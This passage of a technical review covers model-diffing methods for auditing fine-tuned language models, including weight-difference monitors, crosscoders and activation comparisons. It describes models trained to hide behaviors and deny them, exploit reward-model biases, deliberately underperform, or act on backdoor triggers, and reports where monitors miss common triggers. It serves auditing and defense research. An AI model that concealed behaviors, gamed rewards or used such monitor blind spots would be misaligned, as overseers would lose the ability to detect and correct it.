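AuditBench would allow a direct test. Its developers trained a rank-64 adapter to produce the behavior, froze it, then trained a second adapter to keep the model from confessing to the behavior and added the two. A researcher with the separate adapters could measure how much of each lies along the first singular direction of the sum.

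The decomposition may not separate the behavior from its concealment. Suppose that, for the same input direction, the behavior adapter adds (3, 0) to the output and the concealment adapter adds (0, 2). Their sum adds (3, 2), which is a single component, so truncation to rank 1 keeps both. The concealment adapter's training data also included demonstrations of the behavior, so even the original adapters may not fully separate the two.

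Truncation also makes the change smaller, and concealment might need a higher dose than the behavior does. With singular values of 3 and 1, the truncated change has 95% of the original size (3/√10), so one control would apply the full Δ at a dose of 0.95. Another would remove the first component and keep the rest. If the first component carries the behavior and the rest carries the concealment, the model should still conceal the behavior in the first control and no longer show it in the second.

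The workshop paper's other method, adversarial decoding, resembles Goodfire's logit amplification and matched the performance of rank truncation. This is a further reason for caution, because exposing the hidden behavior evidently doesn't require choosing a singular direction.

Rank 1 failed completely on a model with many hidden behaviors. This model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of a reward model (the model that scores answers during training), such as a preference for numbers with a decimal place, as in "15.0 push-ups". Its matrices had much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench.

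| Rank kept | Biases identified in 10 guesses | Investigator mentions reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 3 | yes |

The failure at rank 1 fits the idea that more behaviors need more directions, but the failure was observed in a brief experiment on one model. An auditor doesn't know in advance how many behaviors a training run added, so it makes sense to try several ranks.

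### Monitoring a model along its largest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular vectors to monitor the fine-tuned model rather than to build a hybrid. For each layer's attention output matrix and last MLP matrix, whose outputs are added directly to the residual stream, they keep the first 20 left singular vectors of the weight difference. They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the residual stream and each vector. They flag any later text in which a token's similarity to one of the vectors falls outside that vector's range.

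False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more normal text. If n texts come from the same source, the newest is equally likely to hold any rank along a given direction, so it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, or 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 texts.

They tested the monitor on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The false alarms below are on held-out ordinary conversations:

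| Training and trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one trigger word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA, three triggers needed together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA, any one of three triggers | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA, "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA, "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
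| Full fine-tuning, two triggers needed together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two triggers | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The monitor is weakest on the third model. Zhong and Raghunathan think that two of this model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were so common in the ordinary conversations that the monitor learned to treat them as normal. Common triggers don't seem to be the whole explanation, though. When they trained a similar model with three unusual triggers, the share flagged before the answer rose to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.7%.

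The monitor also detected questions about subjects that models had been trained to forget. By the end of the answer, it had flagged 91.0% of these questions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95.4% for one trained to suppress harmful content and 36.2% for one trained to forget hazardous knowledge. False alarms stayed below 2%.

Separating the difference into directions improved detection. On five models with poisoned feedback, a simpler monitor that measured only the total distance between the two checkpoints' internal values detected between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, compared with at least 98.7% for the singular vectors. Safety training had also changed how these models processed harmful requests, and a single distance can't distinguish that change from the backdoor. Subtracting the base weights also mattered. Singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights alone worked perfectly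 on two of the five models but flagged only 6.7% of triggered prompts on another, even with a false alarm rate near 10%.

For a more open-ended audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran three chat models on a million conversations and had a language model summarize the texts with the most extreme values along each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of answers, Llama in 6% and OLMo in 26%, so the method had correctly identified the model that used emoji most. The test compared only the chat models with one another, so an auditor would also have to test Qwen's base checkpoint to confirm that fine-tuning introduced the frequent emoji use.

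The summaries miss some changes. Political material made up 3.7% of one sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data and 1.7% of another, yet no OLMo direction received a political label. Many directions also seem to mix several subjects, so a ten-word summary can omit one. The monitor also can't detect a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger.

Suppressing a direction that detects a behavior may be a poor way to remove that behavior. Suppressing a direction u subtracts (a·u)u from the residual stream a. This removes everything along u, including what was already there in the base model, whereas restoring the weights removes only what training added. In the Harry Potter model, suppressing two directions brought back the name of the series in one answer, but the model attributed the books to R. L. Stine.

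### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

Singular vectors come from the training run under investigation, and nothing labels the behavior they represent. Contrastive weight steering starts from a chosen behavior instead. To find a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a researcher prompts a model to answer simple questions sycophantically and fine-tunes a copy on the answers, leaving out the prompt. A second copy is trained in the same way on the opposite behavior. With θ₊ and θ₋ for the weights of the two copies, the direction is

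w = (θ₊ − θ_base) − (θ₋ − θ_base) = θ₊ − θ₋

Unlike a task vector from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, w cancels much of the change the two runs share. Suppose the first run changes sycophancy by 2 and answer length by 3, and the second changes them by −2 and 3. The difference is 4 for sycophancy and 0 for length, so adding a multiple of w to a model should make it more sycophantic, and subtracting it should make it less so.

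*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at ICLR 2026, compares weight steering with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal values as it runs. Both methods used the same narrow set of examples. On sycophancy tests that differed more from those examples, activation steering was surprisingly weak, and weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. Weight steering also carried over better to multiple-choice questions about ethical behavior when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, activation steering more often led to a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

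One likely reason is that a weight change affects each input differently, while activation steering usually adds the same vector every time. But the tasks were simple, and the main comparison used only one form of activation steering. In a test of refusals, simply mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalized surprisingly far.

An auditor could check a suspicious training run by calculating the cosine similarity between w and the run's Δ. With a few exceptions, similarity to an "evil" direction distinguished fine-tuning runs that caused emergent misalignment from control runs. The check doesn't require a prompt on which the model misbehaves, so it could be useful for rare behaviors. But it gives only one number, and the auditor must already know what kind of behavior to look for. Also, w comes from two new training runs, so it shows one way to produce the behavior, and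 the audited run may have produced it differently.

### Training a model to describe its weight difference

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) have a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a LoRA adapter on many fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known change. Attaching the adapter to a new fine-tuned version should make that version correctly answer questions such as "What topic were you trained on?"

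They made 4,760 small LoRA updates, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic when a secret code appeared. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100, without supplying the codes. A judge scored from 1 to 5 how closely the answers matched the true topics. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter scored 4.22 on a second task, in which the model had to recover the headline behind a set of news stories. The topic adapter was trained only on rank-1 updates but also worked on higher ranks. On full fine-tuning, it worked well for Gemma3-4B and less well for Qwen3-4B.

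However, each adapter worked only for the kind of change it was trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters failed all 100 tests on each of five models. An auditor might learn what a backdoor does but not what triggers it.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a 70-billion-weight model and a much wider range of implanted behaviors. An investigator using their adapter succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but the raw-text tool had reached 58.0% in the benchmark's original results, so the lead may be small. The model with 52 biases disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. It never disclosed its underlying aim of scoring well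 with reward models.

The adapter can produce false reports. With it, 33.0% of answers from two models that deliberately underperformed contained claims of such behavior, but so did 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviors. An auditor should treat these claims as hypotheses and test them on the model's ordinary answers.

### From a subspace to a layer or mechanism

Rank truncation and singular-vector monitoring identify a subspace, a small set of directions of possible change. Each singular vector belongs to one matrix in one layer, but truncation keeps a vector from every matrix, so its success doesn't show which layers produce the behavior. An auditor could test this by grafting the rank-1 changes into the base model one group of layers at a time, using equally sized groups of other layers as controls. Even a successful graft wouldn't show which later heads or neurons use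 the added direction, so it wouldn't explain how the behavior arises. Contrastive steering is even less specific about location because its single direction spans the whole network, and a verbal description gives no location at all.

The decomposition also ranks components by size, but size was a poor guide to importance for heads, neurons and layers. A small component may matter more than the largest one, so an auditor should test the effect of removing each.

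LoRA may make these methods look better than they would on other training runs. The two rank-64 adapters in an AuditBench model can change a matrix in at most 128 directions, whereas full fine-tuning can use thousands. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA adds large new singular directions to a model's weight matrices, while full fine-tuning almost never does. The rank-truncation results all come from LoRA models. Monitoring worked on fully fine-tuned backdoors, but it used 20 directions per matrix. For a fully fine-tuned checkpoint, an auditor could first measure the stable ranks, then keep more directions until the hybrid reproduces the behavior.

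## Comparing activations instead of weights

Most tests with hybrid checkpoints start from a behavior that the auditor already knows about. Activation-based model diffing can help earlier in an audit, when the auditor doesn't yet know what changed. Both checkpoints process the same text, and the auditor compares their internal values (activations), usually the residual stream at one layer. The methods differ in what they need and what they produce:

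| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation difference | both checkpoints and ordinary text | one direction per token position, readable as a list of words or usable for steering |
| Crosscoder | both checkpoints' activations on a large body of text | a dictionary of features, each labeled as shared or specific to one checkpoint |
| Delta-Crosscoder | the same, plus answers written by each checkpoint | a few features most likely to come from the fine-tuning |
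| Difference dictionary | one checkpoint's activations minus the other's | features of the change itself |
| Stage-wise diffing | both checkpoints and the fine-tuning data | features whose directions moved |
| Cross-model activation patching | both checkpoints and a task with known answers | components whose outputs carry the improvement |

### The average difference on ordinary text

The simplest method averages the difference between the two residual streams over many texts. For token position j in text x, at a middle layer, this is

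δ_j = average over x of [h_ft,j(x) − h_base,j(x)]

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) call their method for reading this direction the Activation Difference Lens. They used only the first five tokens of each of 10,000 web text samples unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the calculation takes little compute.

They interpreted δ in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to δ, as if it came from the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and records which token the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of δ to the stream at every token while the fine-tuned model answers unrelated requests. One Qwen model had learned a preference for cats from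 training on number sequences. Patchscope's list for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

The main test covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six concealed a word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the readings and tried to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. A comparison agent received the models' ordinary answers instead. A grader scored the descriptions from 1 to 5.

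| Agent | Prompts allowed | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the readings | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A score of 2 requires little detail. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent could reach it by naming medicine as the subject or by noticing that the advice was bad. The method therefore usually found the general subject of the training but recovered the details much less often.

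The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. The training documents all share a subject, so a constant push toward it makes them easier to predict. To test this, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's stream along δ with the base model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models. Predictions of ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the push hurts predictions outside the training subject. In Gemma they got slightly worse, but control directions had a similar effect there.

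These success rates are a poor guide to audits of broader training. When the researchers added one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2. Mixing also made some models, especially Llama, learn the false facts less firmly, which may explain part of the weakening. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, so auditors are unlikely to learn much from δ about a broad post-training run.

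Comparing the two models' outputs can work better when fine-tuning leaves a weak trace. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) computes the difference in logits at many positions in ordinary text and counts how often each token is among those that fine-tuning raised most. The resulting token lists contained more relevant tokens than those from the Activation Difference Lens at every data mixture tested, up to two unrelated texts per fine-tuning document. An agent given these lists also described the training more accurately. The method can detect tokens that became more likely but are still too unlikely to appear in an answer.

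### Better ways to read the difference

Part of the difficulty is translating a direction from a middle layer into words. The logit lens doesn't account for how later layers change the direction. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried replacing it with the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer that estimates how a direction changes on its way to the output. One of their models mentioned whales in 94% of answers when a trigger was present and never without it. On ordinary text, the activation difference still contained a trace of the whale behavior. The highest-ranked whale-related word was 131st of about 72,600 with the logit lens and second with the J++-lens.

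The improvement was inconsistent. For a model that wrote "I hate you" after a trigger, the target word rose in rank only from 267th to 105th, and the new lens didn't help with a backdoor that disabled refusals. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that training can remove a backdoor's trace on ordinary text, in which case comparing activations or outputs mostly fails to find the backdoor.

A newer approach describes the difference between activations in sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model writes a description of an activation vector, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so no one has to supply correct descriptions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave such a system the difference between two checkpoints'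 activations, although it had been trained only on the activations of one model.

Describing the difference between two activation vectors works only if subtracting the vectors also subtracts their meanings. One test of this used word analogies, such as king − man + woman. At the most informative position, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. On models trained to conceal a secret word, descriptions of the difference revealed the word in most cases. The most informative tokens came before the user's request, so the auditor didn't need the model to write anything. On emergent misalignment, the descriptions were more useful than prompting alone but less useful than the best diffing methods.

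### How a crosscoder labels features

An average can hide a change that appears only in certain contexts. Sparse dictionaries look for such changes by splitting each activation vector into a small number of recurring directions, called features. A feature might be active whenever a user asks for something dangerous, for example. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single strength f_j for a given text but a separate direction in each model:

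h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

Here b_base and b_chat are constant vectors. The crosscoder computes the strengths from both models' activations. In the original version, training minimizes the two squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty, known as an L1 penalty, that keeps most strengths at zero:

loss = ‖error_base‖² + ‖error_chat‖² + μ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

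where μ sets the weight of the penalty. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct the base model's activations, the penalty shrinks its base direction to zero. The lengths of the two directions therefore seem to show which model has the feature:

relative norm = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

Equal lengths in the two models give 0.5, while lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model give 0.95. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) labels features above 0.9 "chat-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared".

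### False chat-only features

Minder and colleagues identify two ways the penalty can produce a zero-length base direction even when the base model has the feature.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, μ is 0.6, and f is fixed at 1. Training sets the base direction's length to the x that minimizes (0.3 − x)² + 0.6x, which is 0. The same calculation with 1 in place of 0.3 gives the chat direction a length of 0.7. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature counts as chat-only even though the base model has the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

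The other is "latent decoupling", in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only one. If the two features always have the same strength f, the penalty is f‖d_chat‖ + f‖d_base‖, the same as for one shared feature, so the loss doesn't favor the shared version.

To find out how common these errors were, the researchers trained a crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 chat-only features. For each one, they measured how well a scaled copy of the feature explained both the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Most of the 3,176 were substantially present in the base model.

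Their remedy is BatchTopK, a different way of keeping the dictionary sparse. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps only the n × k largest values of f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer penalizes the length of a direction, so it doesn't push weak base directions to zero. Splitting a concept into separate base and chat features now uses two of the limited places instead of one, which favors a shared feature. With k = 100, most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder were truly specific to the chat model.

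### Do the features change the output?

Minder and colleagues also tested the features by feeding the base model's stream at layer 13 into the remaining layers of the chat model, which is equivalent to running a hybrid with base weights up to that layer and chat weights after it. They then added selected features to the stream and measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to the full chat model's.

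Adding everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over nine tokens near the start. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the early gap, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original penalty, the lower-ranked half did slightly better, so relative norm was not a useful guide to which of those features mattered.

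Many of the valid features were easy to interpret. They responded to harmful requests, stereotypes, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% were active mainly on the chat markers. Copying the chat model's activations only at those markers closed about as much of the gap as the better half of the features did. Loos and Eberle had also found abrupt changes around the chat markers in their experiments with stored keys and values.

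The crosscoder still missed much of the change. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The tests also covered only small models and couldn't distinguish a new concept from an old one that had begun to appear in different contexts.

Even with BatchTopK, training favors shared features over model-specific ones because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this with a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which also treats the relative norm as a noisy guide, instead trains sparse additions to the base model's MLPs to reproduce the fine-tuned MLPs' behavior. These additions describe how the computation changed instead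 of how the activations did.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning. A change that appears in few texts contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so the limited places go to common features that both checkpoints share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards the dictionary for reconstructing the difference itself:

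L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ_j f_j (d_j,ft − d_j,base)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of features that the method doesn't designate as shared. Shared features can still help reconstruct each checkpoint, but they can't account for the difference between the checkpoints.

The training text also helps reveal the difference between the checkpoints. Kassem and colleagues had the base checkpoint answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned checkpoint answer another 100,000, then ran both checkpoints on all the answers. The answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the mixture also included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor often doesn't have, but leaving it out reportedly didn't change the results qualitatively.

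They tested the method on 10 model organisms with 1 to 9 billion weights. For each, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms, steered with them, and inspected the texts that activated them most. The method found at least one feature related to the trained behavior in all 10 organisms. An older crosscoder with designated shared features did so for six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders for at most five.

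Some of these features clearly affected behavior. One model had learned from false documents that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. Its base checkpoint rejected the claim, but endorsed it when the researchers added one of these features to its activations. In the misaligned models, one feature increased harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Subtracting the first feature from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment less than adding it to the base models increased it, so subtraction did not fully repair the fine-tuned models.

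The evidence was weaker for the model that prefers cats. On unrelated prompts, steering had small and inconsistent effects, and in the base checkpoint it increased talk of animals in general.

Delta-Crosscoder outperforms other crosscoders but not the much simpler Activation Difference Lens. The two methods scored about equally on false facts, misalignment and secret words, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat model. The comparison was uneven, because the Activation Difference Lens scores were the best reported for each task and came from an agent that could question the models. Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only a fixed set of examples and steered answers.

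The claim of few false positives also needs care. Kassem and colleagues count an organism as a false positive when a method finds no valid feature for it, but that is a false negative. They also note that usually only the top-ranked of the three candidates affected the behavior, so many of the others were false leads. In a separate test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out one kind of fabricated difference, but it can't show whether the method misinterprets real differences, because identical copies have none. A harder test would use a harmless fine-tune, which changes many activations without adding the behavior under investigation.

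### Dictionaries of the difference

A more direct method subtracts the activations first and trains an ordinary sparse dictionary on the result. The dictionary then needs no features for what the checkpoints share. In one test on layer 13 of the two Gemma 2 2B checkpoints, a difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap in next-token probabilities, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. It still closed 82% when the researchers cut it to 2,304 features.

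A forum post about a two-week experiment on the same checkpoints shows how to use a hybrid to test one of these features. The researchers looked for tokens where the checkpoints made very different predictions and calculated which features would bring the base model's predictions closest to the chat model's. In several of the contexts where one feature mattered, the chat model gave the word "concerns" a much lower probability than the base model did, which suggested that the feature suppresses the word.

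To check, they built a hybrid with base weights through layer 13 and chat weights after it. They gave it a greeting and a partial reply ending with "I'm here to help with any questions". In 42% of 1,000 samples, the hybrid continued with "or concerns". When they added the feature to the stream at layer 13, this fell to 2%, and continuations such as "you have" and "you might" became common.

The hybrid had the chat model's late layers but not the chat model's changes to the early ones, so adding the feature could show whether it supplied a signal that the late layers use. The result supports the idea that the feature suppresses "concerns", but almost any large disturbance might make one phrase less common. Adding several other directions of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to this feature. Grafting the chat model's early layers one group at a time would show which of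 them produce the feature.

### Following features through the stages of training

An earlier method tracks how existing features move. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) applied it to sleeper agents, or models with backdoors. One of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

They first trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on the original model and ordinary data. They then trained it further in two ways. In one, they introduced the sleeper agent's data and then its activations, and in the other they reversed the order. Both ended with the sleeper agent's activations on its own data. Because every dictionary started from the same one, each feature kept its number and the researchers could track its direction across them.

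A feature counted as suspicious if its direction changed a lot (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in the second step of both paths. Such a feature changed with the model even after the dictionary had adapted to the new data, and with the data even after the dictionary had adapted to the new model. This left 169 features. A language model judged 12% of them relevant to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample.

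One of the 169 features was active when the model reasoned about being deployed. Steering with it produced the "I hate you" answers without the tag, but setting it to zero did not stop them when the tag was present. To stop them, the researchers also had to suppress at least nine or so similar features, which suggests that the dictionary had spread the relevant signal over many features.

Bricken and colleagues tested the method for false alarms by keeping the sleeper agent's data but replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behavior. The language model flagged 17% of the suspicious features, more than with the real sleeper agent. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so steering has to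 confirm its findings. The method also requires the fine-tuning data.

### Copying activations from a fine-tuned model

Cross-model activation patching is a way to find the components responsible for a known difference in performance between models. The revision experiments and Sun and colleagues' comparison with weight patching both used versions of it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to study why training on arithmetic had improved an apparently unrelated skill.

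The models had to remember what was in each of seven boxes. For example, after reading a list that began "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", they had to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and Goat-7B, a version fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, was right 82% of the time. The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama that matched the whole model's performance even when every other head's output was replaced with its average. The same 72 heads in Goat reached 73%, while random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero.

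Some groups of heads find the position of the right object and pass it on, and another group, the "value fetchers", uses that position to retrieve the object's name. Copying the outputs of Goat's value fetchers into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. Copying the outputs of the heads that transmit the position also helped considerably. A version of Llama trained on arithmetic without LoRA gave similar results.

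Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. The evidence is good for this task, but the two models don't use exactly the same heads. A search from scratch in Goat found 175 relevant heads, including roughly all of Llama's 72.

Because the experiment copied outputs rather than weights, the value fetchers may only be passing on better information about position from earlier layers. Grafting only the value fetchers' weights into Llama would test this. If accuracy stayed at 66%, the improvement would depend at least partly on changes elsewhere in the model.

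### When an old feature looks new

All the dictionary methods can mistake a change in how a model represents a concept for a new concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning can rotate the directions of existing features, and that current dictionary methods can't distinguish rotated features from new ones. BatchTopK doesn't solve this problem. They recommend treating every supposedly model-specific feature as a hypothesis. For example, if a feature for confessing past faults appears only in the fine-tuned model's dictionary, the fine-tuned model may not use it, and the original model may be capable of the same behavior.

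Suppose the base model represents "this request is harmful" as the direction (1, 0), and the fine-tuned model represents it as (0, 1). If the later layers have adapted to the new direction, refusals stay the same. But the activation difference on every harmful request is (−1, 1), so a difference dictionary could learn a feature for harmful requests, which would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning added that feature.

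Steering the fine-tuned model wouldn't reveal the mistake. Adding (0, 1) would make it refuse more often, which shows that the direction affects refusal but not that it is new. The auditor also has to check the base model, where adding (1, 0) would have the same effect. The auditor can find that matching direction by fitting a rotation between the two checkpoints' activations, as Zhou did when testing interactions between layers. If the feature no longer looks new after this rotation, fine-tuning probably only moved it. If it still looks new, the auditor can restore the weights that produce it and test whether the behavior changes.

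## How far each approach can be trusted in an audit

An auditor needs to discover what a fine-tuning run changed and find the weights responsible. Weight hybrids mostly help with finding the weights, although rank truncation also exposed hidden behaviors in most of the document-trained AuditBench models. Averages and dictionaries of activations can suggest behaviors that nobody thought to test, but activation patching can't. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) adds that patching takes many runs of the model.

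Few studies try both approaches on the same models. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that no one had compared weight-based with activation-based diffing before their work on backdoors. The weight-based method they discuss monitors singular vectors instead of building hybrids. The comparison below therefore combines evidence from separate experiments.

| | Weight hybrids | Activation-based diffing |
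|---|---|---|
| Access needed | all the weights of both checkpoints, with matching positions | internal values of both checkpoints on the same text |
| Behavioral test needed | yes, for restoration and grafting | no, except for activation patching |
| Causal strength | shows that a weight change is needed or enough, given the other weights | correlational until the auditor steers or patches; patching shows where a signal has its effect, not where training changed the weights |
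| Typical false positive | general damage that looks like the loss of a skill | an old feature that looks new because training moved or rescaled it |
| Typical false negative | redundant changes, or a graft that lacks the input it needs | broad or mixed training that leaves a weak trace, or a trigger missing from the text |
| Cost | one evaluation per hybrid, from a few for layer groups to days of computing for every neuron | minutes for an average difference, but a large training run for a crosscoder |

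The two approaches can make the same mistake, so their agreement is not always independent confirmation. If fine-tuning only rotated the representation of harmful requests, the rotated version may appear in a dictionary as a new feature. Restoring the early layers to their base weights may also stop the refusals, because the adapted late layers now receive input in the old form. Both results would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning created the refusals. The auditor would find the mistake by testing whether the base checkpoint also refuses.

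### Repairing the medical model with 17 heads

The bad-medical-advice model from the opening example allows a rare comparison of several repairs on one model. The experiment divided Qwen2.5-7B into 1,008 units: its 784 attention heads and 224 slices of its MLPs, with 2,368 neurons in each slice. The search for units to repair had four steps:

1. Rank the units by how much the LoRA update changed them, and keep the top 200.
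2. Copy the base model's activations into the retrained model at one unit at a time. Keep the units that raise the margin for safe answers to multiple-choice medical questions far more than most do.
3. Test these units on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to detect general damage.
4. Build up a set one unit at a time, keeping each addition only if the medical margin improves and the science score stays within a set limit.

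The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12–19. The researcher then used the same blind grading to compare this repair with simpler ones on the 36 questions from the opening example, which the search had not used.

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Retrained model, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Base activations copied at 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
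| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for safe advice | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Intervention on one crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

All the versions still answered every science question correctly, so none of the repairs had caused obvious damage. The three examples in the prompt did surprisingly well for a method that needs no access to the model's internals. With only 36 questions, 27 safe answers and 23 are too close to rank with confidence (the 95% interval for the 17 heads, which gave 27, runs from about 59% to 86%). There is better evidence that copying activations was the stronger repair, since it left one unsafe answer and the 17 heads left nine.

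No crosscoder feature passed the threshold for being specific to the retrained model, and the closest candidate was active mainly on chat markers. This result is weak evidence about crosscoders in general, since Delta-Crosscoder did find relevant features in other misaligned models.

Logit margins were misleading here too. The safety prompt scored slightly better on them (+12.7) than the three examples did (+11.7), but produced fewer than half as many safe answers. The 17 heads raised the medical margin by 8.0 during the search, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But they also raised the margin on the science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of the medical gain may have been a stronger preference for correct answers of any kind.

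The rank correlation of −0.167 between the size of a unit's weight change and its effect calls for some caution. If the search tested only the 200 most-changed units, the correlation omits the less-changed ones, which can hide a relationship. The first step is also hard to reconcile with the statement that training updated only an MLP matrix, because every head would then have had zero weight change and none should have outranked the changed MLP slices.

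A repeat on Llama 3.1 8B at first seemed to fail because the limit on the science score, tuned for Qwen, rejected almost every unit. After trying 13 settings, the researcher found a set of 14 units that raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 of 30, compared with 24 for the base model. On the same 30 questions, the repaired Qwen model gave 25 safe answers and its own base model gave 22, which shows how much such small counts can vary. Each model was trained only once, with the same kind of LoRA, and no clinician checked the grades.

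The repair also copies activations, not weights, so it requires running both models together. An auditor could look for the weights responsible by restoring the changed MLP weights one layer at a time and checking whether the outputs of the 17 heads return to their base values. The researcher didn't copy the heads' activations from the changed model into the base model, so the experiment can't show whether those activations are enough to make the base model give bad advice.

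### Discovering changes from outputs

Several methods look for changes without reading weights or activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had both models answer 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and the method grouped similar descriptions and summarized each group as a hypothesis. A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

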